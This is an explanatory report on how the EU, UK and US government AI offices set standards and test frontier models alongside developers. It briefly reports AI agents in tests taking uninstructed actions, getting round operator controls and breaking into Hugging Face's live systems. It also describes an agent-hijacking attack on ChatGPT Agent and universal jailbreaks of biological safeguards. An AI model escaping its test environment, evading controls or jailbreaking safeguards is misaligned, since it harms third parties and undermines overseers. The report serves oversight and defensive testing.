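# The role of government AI offices in setting standards and testing frontier AI alongside the private sector

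## What is a government AI office, and what are standards and testing?

A government AI office is a public body with technical staff that tests advanced AI or develops standards for it, with or without legal powers. The United Kingdom opened the first one in 2023, and the United States and the European Union followed within months. The companies that build the models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also run their own tests, as do non-profits, private firms and university researchers. Each office therefore has to decide which work to do itself, which to leave to others, and which to check once others have done it.

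### Frontier models and evaluations

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means one model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, without separate training for each job. Models that were at the frontier in 2023 are no longer there, because newer models are more capable.

Governments that want to attach duties or procedures to such models need a more precise definition, and they have chosen different ones. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places extra duties on developers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable general-purpose models. The US definition is narrower. Under the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a model becomes a "covered frontier model"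 when its hacking abilities pass a threshold in a classified test. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. A model that was very capable in biology but mediocre at hacking could meet the EU definition but not the US one.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British office's founding paper, refers to "thorough assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties", and most of its examples fall under three headings.

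Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. A tester might check whether it can break into a simulated computer network, or how far it could help someone with little training to make a chemical weapon. Safeguard evaluations measure the defences around those abilities, such as a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The tester acts as an attacker, and the British paper describes methods ranging from automated or hand-made attacks on the full system to close study of a single component. Behavioural evaluations examine what a model does when it has a choice, such as whether it deceives the people overseeing it or resists their attempts to intervene. This differs from measuring ability, because a model may be able to deceive but rarely do so.

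A model's success on a test is stronger evidence about its abilities than its failure. If a model breaks into the test network, it can break into networks of that kind, but if it fails, the tester may have prompted it badly or given it too few tools or too little computing time. Bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. The British paper says weak elicitation causes an "evaluation-capability gap", in which evaluators underestimate the system. It also says that evaluations may not find the limits of a model's abilities or prove that its safeguards work, and commits the new institute to not labelling any system "safe" for that reason.

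Pre-deployment testing happens before the public can use a model, when the developer can still change it or hold it back. After release, testers can use evidence that did not exist earlier, such as usage data and incident reports.

### What "standard" can mean

A standard is, broadly, a shared written way of doing or measuring something. In AI policy, the word covers documents with very different levels of authority, and treating them as equivalent causes a lot of confusion about what government AI offices do.

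A measurement method is a procedure for turning a test into a result that someone else can reproduce and interpret. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks. Its score on those tasks is exactly 60 per cent, but as an estimate of its success on all tasks of that sort, the score has a standard error of about five percentage points (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), so a rival that solves 65 may be no better. This calculation also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of all such tasks, which test designers can rarely guarantee. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, addresses such problems in a document numbered AI 800-3, arguing that evaluators get statistically sounder results if they state which statistical model they use to analyse their scores.

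A best-practice guide gives voluntary advice on doing a whole job well. For example, in October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which offers ten practices for companies whose AI agents, during training or testing, take significant actions that nobody instructed and get round their operator's controls. The practices include monitoring the agents, shutting them down, keeping the evidence and notifying the government. NIST's draft guide *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives advice on studies that evaluate "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with an AI model's help than without it. The draft is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

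A code of practice is a voluntary document that sets out how developers can meet a law's requirements. A company that declines the code must still meet those requirements. The AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and manage their risks. According to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, codes written with help from industry, scientists and civil society would put those obligations into practice. The code for general-purpose models is based on Article 56 of the Act, and the EU AI Office leads the drafting, according to *EU AI Office* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies.

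A formal technical standard is one that a recognised standards body adopts through a set procedure. ISO and IEC do this worldwide, while CEN, CENELEC and ETSI do it for Europe. A standard that a European body writes at the Commission's request can become a harmonised standard. If a company follows a harmonised standard, the authorities start by assuming that it has met the law. A code of practice for general-purpose models is a separate document with different authors, although it also helps a company show that it is complying with the same Act.

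NIST makes a similar distinction on its AI overview page, *Super intelligence*, between the voluntary guidelines and tools it produces itself and the "voluntary and market-driven" international technical standards whose development it only supports. So a politician who announces that an office will "set standards" for AI may mean anything from a statistical procedure to a document with legal effect.

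### Who tests

The developer of an AI model tests it first and sees more of it than anyone else. Its staff can examine the model during training, run it without safeguards and repeat a test as often as they like, but they work for a company that wants to sell the model. In 2023 the UK government observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and that outsiders could not verify the results.

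A government office has no product to sell and answers to the public through ministers or commissioners. Its access depends on what the developer agrees to show it or what the law lets it demand.

An independent external evaluator is a tester from outside both the developer and the government, such as METR or Apollo Research. These groups specialise in testing frontier models. Like a government office without legal powers, they need the developer's consent to see anything the public cannot. They get the closest access in an embedded evaluation, where they work with employee-like access to a developer over an extended period.

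Academic researchers usually have less access to AI models than companies or government offices do, and often work with models that anyone can use. They contribute testing methods as much as judgments about particular models. A university group that invents a better test for deception may never run it on an unreleased model, but a company or a government office can.

In practice, these groups work together. The British and American offices have jointly tested models before release. The American office's mandate provides for voluntary agreements with both developers and private evaluators. AISI publishes some of its testing tools, including the software package Inspect, so that other researchers can use and build on them.

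### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. It grew out of a provisional agreement on the Act between negotiators for the Council of the EU and the European Parliament, which the Council announced in its press release *Artificial intelligence act* (9 December 2023). Accounts of the deal differed on what the new office would do. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported a role in "contributing to the development of standards and testing practices". *Spotlight AI Act*, in the European law journal eucrim, said the office would set standards and conduct tests itself.

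Each account turned out to be half right. The office coordinates with CEN, CENELEC and ETSI on standards, but those bodies write them. The stronger account is right about testing, because the Act lets the Commission evaluate models, demand information and corrective measures from their developers, and impose sanctions.

The European Commission set up the European AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, months before the AI Act entered into force that August. According to the Commission's *European AI Office*, its duties include developing tools and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models, deciding which models pose systemic risk, drawing up codes of practice and investigating possible breaches. The office is also supposed to promote AI across the European economy, which means encouraging the industry it supervises.

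### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, later called the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government started in April 2023 to build technical expertise on advanced AI inside the state. That November, the government hosted the first major international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and turned the taskforce into the institute.

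The founding paper gave the institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI, and three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. It also specified that the institute "is not a regulator" and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model, so a company can release a model even if the institute's tests produce a worrying result.

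In early 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the change as broadening the mandate to include AI-enabled cyber threats and hostile uses of AI. That description is generous, because the 2023 paper already listed cyber-crime among its priorities and had a heading for societal harms such as bias and discrimination, which are not among the research areas the institute now gives as examples. Those examples include cyber misuse, safeguards, human influence and the resilience of society.

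The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, and gets access to unreleased ones through its working relationships with the companies.

### CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute

The American office has changed its name twice, and its mission changed far more with the first change than with the second. It is part of NIST, within the Department of Commerce. The government announced it as the US AI Safety Institute at the British summit in November 2023, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page.

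On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and gave the office six tasks. Some are ordinary work for a testing body. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons, and helps industry develop voluntary standards. Other tasks reflect economic and strategic rivalry with other countries. CAISI compares American systems with those of adversaries, looks for backdoors in their systems, and represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"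 by foreign governments.

That second side was still prominent in March 2026, when a presentation by NIST (2026) listed AI adoption across the US economy first among CAISI's focus areas and also included competition with China. In May, NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the name of its consortium of outside organisations, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). The June executive order then assigned the classified testing of cyber abilities to the security agencies and the Treasury, with NIST's director in a consulting role, while CAISI kept the unclassified work.

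The second name change followed Executive Order 14434, signed by President Trump on 29 September 2026, which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that SI keeps the existing definition of AI in US law, although the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one for Congress. By October CAISI was publishing as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is the same office, and the six tasks listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

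The new vocabulary can mislead outsiders. An "SI evaluation" by NIST is an evaluation of current AI models, but elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) noted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Giella added that some federal agencies were still saying "AI" in December.

CAISI also tests models whose developers have not agreed to testing. Several Chinese companies release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. In 2026, CAISI assessed two such open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. To test American companies' unreleased models, it needs the companies' consent, as AISI does.

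| Office | Legal power over developers | Main task | Source of model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can evaluate models, demand information and corrective measures, and impose sanctions | Supervising general-purpose AI models under the AI Act | Legal powers under the Act, alongside cooperation with developers |
| AISI (UK) | None | Testing and research to inform governments | Companies' voluntary cooperation, before and after release |
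| CAISI (US) | None | Unclassified national-security testing, guidelines and support for voluntary standards | Voluntary agreements; public download for open-weight models |

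## Why should a government test models that companies already test?

The case for public testing has to rest on something that a company's own tests lack. Developers test their models first and have the most exposure to them, so an office that only repeated those tests would spend public money to learn what the company already knew.

### The case for public testing

A company that tests its own model has a financial interest in the result. A bad score can delay a launch or force restrictions that customers dislike, so the company has a reason to choose easy tests, stop looking for problems early or present the findings favorably. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh compare AI with cars, toys, aircraft and drugs, whose makers cannot simply vouch for their own products. They go too far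 in writing that AI safety claims "still rely entirely" on evaluations by the companies or by vendors the companies select, since AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year, according to *Our First Year* by its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung. But the companies that create AI are also key players in designing and marketing its evaluations, according to Abdu and Jacobs in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*.

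Hiring a private tester solves only part of this problem, because a firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that the frontier companies would fund. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023 and now runs an AI company, objects that this "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured" (Taylor, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, 2026). A government office does not need the contract, but without legal powers it does need the company to grant it access for future tests, which gives it a milder reason not to offend the company.

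Governments also know things that companies do not. To judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which steps in building it are hard, and some of that knowledge is secret. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) lists four benefits that any independent tester can provide: verifying companies' claims, helping developers improve their safeguards, advancing the science of testing and keeping governments informed. It lists a fifth that only state testers can provide, which is bringing national security information into the tests. Detailed risk modelling, which traces how a model's ability could lead to real harm, often requires highly sensitive information about methods and likely attackers.

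The United States has relied on this argument more than most countries. The June 2026 executive order created a classified test of models' hacking ability, which may well give the government better evidence but leave everyone else with almost none. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. Liu wants federally funded research centres, which have secure facilities and take no money from developers, to assess the standards. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies faced a lawsuit in September 2026, and criticism for revealing so little about how they test frontier models.

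A third argument is that companies have too little reason to develop and share testing methods. A good published test is what economists call a public good, because anyone can use it and one person's use leaves no less for others. The company that paid for it therefore gets only a fraction of the benefit and has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, add that those who learn most from inside access may prefer to keep what they learn to themselves, citing oil companies' research on climate change and the auditors who withheld information in the Enron accounting scandal.

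They also found that firms share readily when they benefit from it, as in telecommunications. AI companies already share some of what they know. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, for example, collects advice from the industry body's member companies, but says that the science of measuring AI safety is still immature. So the gap is narrower than the economic argument suggests. Companies will publish general advice, but none has much reason to fund an expensive test that would most likely reveal problems with every company's products, including its own. Testing after release is also weak. Gasser et al. (2026) report in *AI's Measurement Trap* that assessment before release still gets far more money and attention than performance in the real world.

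AISI's free software package Inspect is the clearest example of an office filling such a gap, since other governments and some leading developers now use it voluntarily. According to *Regulatory Markets* (2023, later updated), a paper on private regulation, neither the US nor the UK government has required anyone to use the evaluation tools it develops.

Finally, a minister who is deciding whether to regulate an industry needs facts from someone other than the industry. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute (2024), analysed a set of language models' answers to 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5 per cent in 2021 to 60 per cent in 2023. A single company has little reason to run the same questions on its rivals' models year after year, but a government trying to see where the technology is heading has reason to. Ilott and Leung describe the results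 as an empirical basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene".

That only works if the office is free to deliver bad news, and an office that is independent of the companies may not be independent of politicians. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, two former officials said CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its research. Critics feared the White House might mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought the closer tie might bring it more prominence and money.

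### The case for company testing

The developer's biggest advantage is access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) explains that evaluations require data, logs and access to the model, most of which frontier companies hold and protect. A developer's staff can inspect the training data, compare partly trained versions and ask the engineer who built a feature why it behaves oddly. An outsider usually gets a finished or nearly finished model and a list of company contacts.

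Access also lets a company test a model during training, when it can still change the training if it finds a dangerous ability. Taylor compares this with making computer chips, where measuring a wafer at every step shows which step went wrong while there is time to act, rather than only showing at the end that the wafer failed. He regards frontier AI evaluation today as largely testing of finished models.

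Testing also takes a lot of computing power when a model works alone for hours, using tools and retrying when it fails. The developer already controls the machines that trained the model, but an outsider has to buy computing time or ask for it.

A government office can report that a safeguard fails, but only the developer can retrain the model, add a filter or postpone the launch. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), a framework for assessing AI's effects on people and society, gives developers the primary responsibility for such evaluations because they know and control what they are building. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) distinguish paying for evaluations from carrying them out. Companies stand to gain most from advanced models, so there is a case for making them pay for most of the testing, but it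 does not follow that they should do all of it.

Deep access doesn't guarantee competence, either. In the summer of 2026, according to Taylor, a system running OpenAI's models in a hacking test found a security loophole and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in five days before OpenAI realised that its own test was responsible. Public testers have had problems too. The AI Security Institute has published its own incident report about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" during a routine cyber evaluation.

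### Who should run a test

Stein and colleagues looked for an answer in industries that have faced the question for longer. They use "audit" broadly, to include evaluations, inspections and monitoring, and apply it to how a company governs its risks, how well it protects its systems, and the model itself. Every audit has three stages, which are developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. A government might take on only one of them.

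Their nine cases cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The online platforms case is from the EU, and the other eight are from the US. They used these cases to derive a three-step procedure.

1. Judge how critical the audit is. Criticality rises with the harm that outsiders could suffer, the uncertainty about the risk, the cost of verifying the company's claims and the sensitivity of the information involved. A critical audit calls for a public body, or for an auditor whom a public body appoints.
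2. Ask who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, money, expertise and access. The number of audits matters here. A public body can study a few aircraft designs closely, but it cannot examine every radio device on the market.
3. Match the auditor to the answers. The candidates are public bodies, auditors whom public bodies appoint, auditors whom the company selects, and the company's own staff. A company should select its own auditor only where people understand the risk well and the test is standardised.

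The second step rests partly on market concentration, which the paper measures with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. The paper assumes that two AI firms hold 25 per cent each and four hold 12.5 per cent each, which gives 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875, compared with 1,500 for nuclear power. With so few developers, there are few audits to do, and a slow-moving public body might keep up.

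Applied to AI, the procedure divides the work between public bodies and private auditors by how much the tester can see inside the model. A black-box test examines only the model's inputs and outputs. A white-box test also examines its internal workings, and a grey-box test falls in between. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take a direct part in grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security. They would leave governance audits, most security audits and standardised black-box tests to private auditors under public oversight.

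The procedure's result depends heavily on the first judgment, which is very uncertain for AI. The paper scores each industry's conditions from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and averages them. Nuclear cybersecurity got 2.66, aviation 2.43, and company accounts and radio devices 1.43 each. AI could fall anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, a range that runs from below power-grid cybersecurity to above nuclear cybersecurity. Somebody who considers the risks of AI modest could follow the same steps and conclude that private auditors should do the work. The paper more or less acknowledges this by making its advice conditional on policymakers agreeing with its assessment of the risk. Its case studies also show who audits each industry but don't measure whether the audits work.

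The paper's August 2025 revision has a new title, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations -- AISIs?*. Governments have since moved part of the way towards its advice. The American order of June 2026 gave classified hacking tests to security agencies, as the paper's first step would, and the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate models itself. But the paper also recommended that regulators guarantee access, and British and American offices still need companies' consent to see unreleased models. Washington is even further from meeting the paper's call for hundreds of auditing staff in large jurisdictions. The Associated Press described the responsible office there as "tiny".

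### Who should design a test

The person who runs a test need not have designed it. Designing a test means deciding which harm to look for, turning it into questions or tasks, choosing how to draw out the model's abilities and writing the marking scheme. Thurnherr and colleagues describe four ways to organise this work.

An office can design the test alone, which protects secrets and independence but is expensive and doesn't help outside testers grow. It can work with hired experts, which adds their skills but requires more coordination. It can give grants to outside groups, which have room to experiment but less supervision. Or it can leave the design to the company, which can do it cheaply and expertly but has a conflict of interest.

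To choose between these, the memo first considers who is capable of designing the test and then which of them is suitable. It refers to nine criteria but numbers only eight. Four concern the risk: the specialist knowledge it demands, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency, and whether the designer has a real incentive to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily someone else can verify that the test works.

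Some organisations lack the access they need to design a particular test. A university group without security clearance, for example, cannot design a test around classified weapons data, however good its biologists are. Among the organisations that could design the test, the paper recommends whichever would produce an effective one fastest, provided it is independent enough for the risk in question. Verification can make up for some lack of independence. A company's conflict of interest does less damage if a public office would quickly notice a poorly designed test than if the flaw took years to surface.

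Some of the memo's judgments have become dated since January 2025. It rated the information needed for black-box hacking tests as only moderately sensitive, and suggested that offices pay several outside groups to design them. In 2026 the US government began building a classified test for the same kind of ability. Outside groups can still write useful hacking tests, but they have no access to the most consequential American one. The memo also warned that a public office could become a "single point of failure" if it lost its funding, and recommended supporting enough outside testers that the work would survive a weakened office. That warning has held up better, given that CAISI lost two directors in 2026 and stopped publishing.

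### Three tests, sorted

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon, whether it can hack computer networks by itself, and whether it makes dangerous mistakes in a minority language, such as giving the wrong medicine dose in Welsh. Together, the two papers' criteria imply a different division of labour for each question.

| Test | Sensitivity | Expertise | Cost | Conflict of interest | Who should run it |
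|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | High if it uses classified information, much lower for published science | Biologists and weapons specialists | High for studies with human participants | Strong, since a bad result could delay release | The office for the classified part, publicly funded researchers for the rest, and the developer for early screening |
| Autonomous hacking | Medium to high | Security specialists inside and outside government | High, because of computing and secure test environments | Strong, for the same reason | The developer during training, then the office, with private evaluators on unclassified tests |
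| Errors in Welsh | Low | Fluent speakers who know the subject | Little computing, but many hours of human marking | Mostly a weak incentive to look | A university or language body with public funding |

Biological testing involves two kinds of test. Thurnherr and colleagues would have a public office design any test that uses deep access to the model to examine detailed weapons instructions, because it may require secrets that only government experts hold. But they warn against exaggerating the need for clearance. Testers can learn a lot by asking the model harmless laboratory questions, such as why an experiment went wrong. For these tests, they prefer to rely on several publicly funded outside groups, and perhaps to require companies to produce tests that others can verify.

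The best unclassified test is an uplift study that measures how much more a model helps than existing tools, such as a search engine. Few governments have pushed for such studies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found them only twice in its sample, in the EU's code of practice and in AISI's 2024 approach. Uplift studies are also slow and costly, so it makes sense to run one occasionally and use the results to interpret cheaper question sets, which the developer can run on every new version.

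The developer should test for hacking ability first, because the ability may appear during training and the company needs to contain the model from that point on. The office should then run its own version of the test before release, using what its security agencies know about real attackers. It should not just accept the company's score, since a hacking result can decide whether a launch goes ahead. Private evaluators can run the unclassified tasks in parallel if they can build a test environment the model cannot escape, though last summer's incidents suggest this is difficult.

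A company has little to hide about how its model performs in Welsh, but it also has few Welsh-speaking customers and therefore little reason to check. A fluent speaker can test the public version without secret information or access to unreleased models. The Frontier Model Forum points out that small changes in wording matter even more when a test concerns a particular culture or context, so translating an English test by machine and marking the answers the same way would save money but make the results less reliable. The office can help most by providing money and a common marking guide. Governments have already tried something similar. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a joint exercise in February 2025 in which Britain's institute led the cybersecurity tests and Singapore's led the multilingual tests and wrote the marking guide, while Japan's translated the dataset into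 ten languages and analysed the Japanese results itself.

### Objections to public testing

Some of what a public office does will duplicate company work. If the company has already run a standard set of multiple-choice questions correctly, running it again adds almost nothing, and the AI Security Institute tries to choose areas where it would not repeat others' work. For serious risks, though, a second test can catch what the first missed, mainly if the office uses its own methods. Suppose the company has a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability and the office, working independently, has the same. The chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. If the office copies the company's prompts and tools, the two will tend to miss the same things, and the chance that both miss the ability rises towards 30 per cent.

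A more troubling objection is that government testing shifts responsibility from the developer to the state. A company could do less checking because it expects the government to catch problems, or defend itself after an accident by saying that officials had examined the model. The AI Safety Institute has tried to prevent this from the start. It called its work a "secondary check", and Ilott and Leung wrote that its tests are not "government safety certificates".

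Those disclaimers help, but they cannot stop a company from advertising that a government tested its model. The risk grows if a law makes release depend on official approval, because the official who signs then takes part in the decision. The American order avoids that arrangement. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, says that nothing in its testing section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The drawback, as in Britain, is that a developer can release a model despite an alarming test result.

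The hardest objection to answer is that public testing always lags behind the models. The office gets access to a model late and must test it quickly, and by the time it has perfected a test for one generation, the next has arrived. Taylor, who helped build the NIST effort, says its evaluation teams needed to work inside and alongside the companies but had neither the money nor the access to do so.

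Preparation reduces the delay. The AI Security Institute designs, reviews and approves its experiments and drafts its report before it receives a model, so that testers can start at once. It has also considered doing most of its work on an earlier "proxy" that closely resembles the model due for release, although nobody yet knows how similar the two must be. A trend like the one in the microbiology scores is useful to a minister even if it arrives months after a launch. But if the aim is to stop a dangerous release, the objection holds until the office can test models earlier.

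### What "complementing, not replacing" requires

The developer has to run its own full set of tests whether or not a government office plans to test the model. It then has to share the results so that the office can calibrate its own tests and avoid using a short testing period on questions already answered. The AI Security Institute asks for this, and for regular technical discussions with the staff who know the model best. It also asks for a version of the model without the usual refusals, because testers learn little about what a model can do when it refuses.

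The office cannot share information with the company quite as freely as the company can share it with the office. If the office hands over its complete test, the company could train a model to pass it, either deliberately or by letting the questions get into the training data. But a company told only that its safeguards failed cannot fix them. The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing some of a test's questions and hiding the others, so that outside experts can judge the test's quality without compromising it. An office could similarly share some questions with a developer, along with enough detail about each failure for the engineers to reproduce it.

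The office has to give up tests that others can do just as well. It should keep those that need secret information and those where a company's word is not enough. It should also spend some of its remaining time reviewing how private auditors work, as Stein and colleagues recommend. That means turning down some interesting research, which may be difficult for an office staffed by researchers.

Both sides also need to agree before testing on what will follow a bad result. Stein and colleagues ask developers to commit in advance to specific actions for specific test results. For instance, a company might promise to delay release if the office gets past the model's biological safeguards within a set number of hours. Without such a promise, the two sides start arguing about what a result means only after they have seen it, when the launch date is approaching and the company is free to decide that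 the result means very little.

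## What can an office achieve when companies cooperate voluntarily?

AISI and CAISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and a developer that agrees once may refuse the next time. Even so, both offices have obtained models and internal documents that the public never sees, and two leading companies have changed their defences after government testers reported their findings. In the autumn of 2026, however, Britain learned how easily such access can stop.

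### How an agreement works

American agreements take the form of a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what two sides intend to do but usually isn't enforceable in court. The US office signed its first two in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements provided for the office to have access to major new models before and after release, and the office planned to suggest ways the companies could make the models safer.

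On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the White House's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* confirmed that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda. So a new administration can change the purpose of a voluntary agreement if the company agrees.

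The AI Security Institute (AISI) works on a similar basis. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI.

A test under such an agreement starts with the company deciding what to share. NIST reports that developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards, but does not specify how often or which developers. These versions let testers get round a model's refusals. They also help testers build attacks in stages, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic supplied versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer of defence.

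NIST's announcements don't specify how long testing lasts, but the June 2026 executive order does for models whose hacking abilities cross its classified threshold. Under the order, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Because those partners get the model early, the government's 30 days may end well before the public launch.

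The findings then go to the company and to the government. The company needs them quickly if it is going to fix anything before release. In 2025 OpenAI and AISI staff met roughly once a week, and Anthropic was in daily contact with its government testers during critical phases. On the government side, CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies, and evaluators from across government may join CAISI's tests. Officials can therefore learn of a dangerous ability even if the company releases the model unchanged, which it is free to do.

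A company's unreleased model and the design of its safeguards would be valuable to competitors and hackers, so the order makes access subject to requirements on nondisclosure, cybersecurity, intellectual property and "insider risk", the danger that someone with authorised access leaks or steals the material. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering so much sensitive detail in federal systems could attract attackers. It also notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

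By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. That is a lot for a small office, but the total is hard to interpret because several evaluations may concern the same model, and a quick check of one ability may count as much as a month's work on a complete product. The announcement gives no results and does not break the total down by company, by risk, or by whether testing took place before or after release.

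### What companies fixed

The most detailed evidence dates from 12 September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two offices.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI's team found two previously unknown security flaws. The team at first thought OpenAI's other protections blocked attackers from using the flaws, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. This attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

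CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent is the clearest public example of a government test leading to a fix, though the fix came after release. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the product after launch. The case supports the claim that government specialists can find flaws a company missed, particularly when they know both ordinary software security and machine learning. It also suggests that an office that stops testing on launch day will miss flaws.

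AISI began working with OpenAI in May 2025, before the release of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Its testers attacked the safeguards meant to stop people using these products for biological harm, and continued through the launches in July and August. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check for dangerous requests. The testers would break a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the testers would try again.

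AISI's testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules, and some to further training of the filters. According to OpenAI, AISI concluded that the complete system had become substantially stronger. AISI could still find "universal" attacks, which work across many forbidden requests, but by the end these took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, but an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before succeeding.

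It is less clear how much of the improvement was due to AISI. OpenAI also put its biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, in three campaigns, and worked with other outside groups. One would expect all of this work together to produce a stronger system by the end of the summer.

Anthropic reports that CAISI and AISI tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to detect attempts to get around a model's safeguards, before it deployed them with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The two offices found weaknesses both before and after deployment. Anthropic addressed most of them with patches or better detection, but one attack exposed a problem in the design, and Anthropic restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness. The redesign is stronger evidence of influence than a patch because it takes a company far more time. Anthropic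 doesn't give the date of the redesign, so it may have come before or after a launch.

Anthropic also compares government testers with its public bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Bounties bring in many varied reports from many people, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle attacks that require deep knowledge of the system. If that is right, an office with privileged access wastes that access by looking for simple flaws that a bounty would find anyway.

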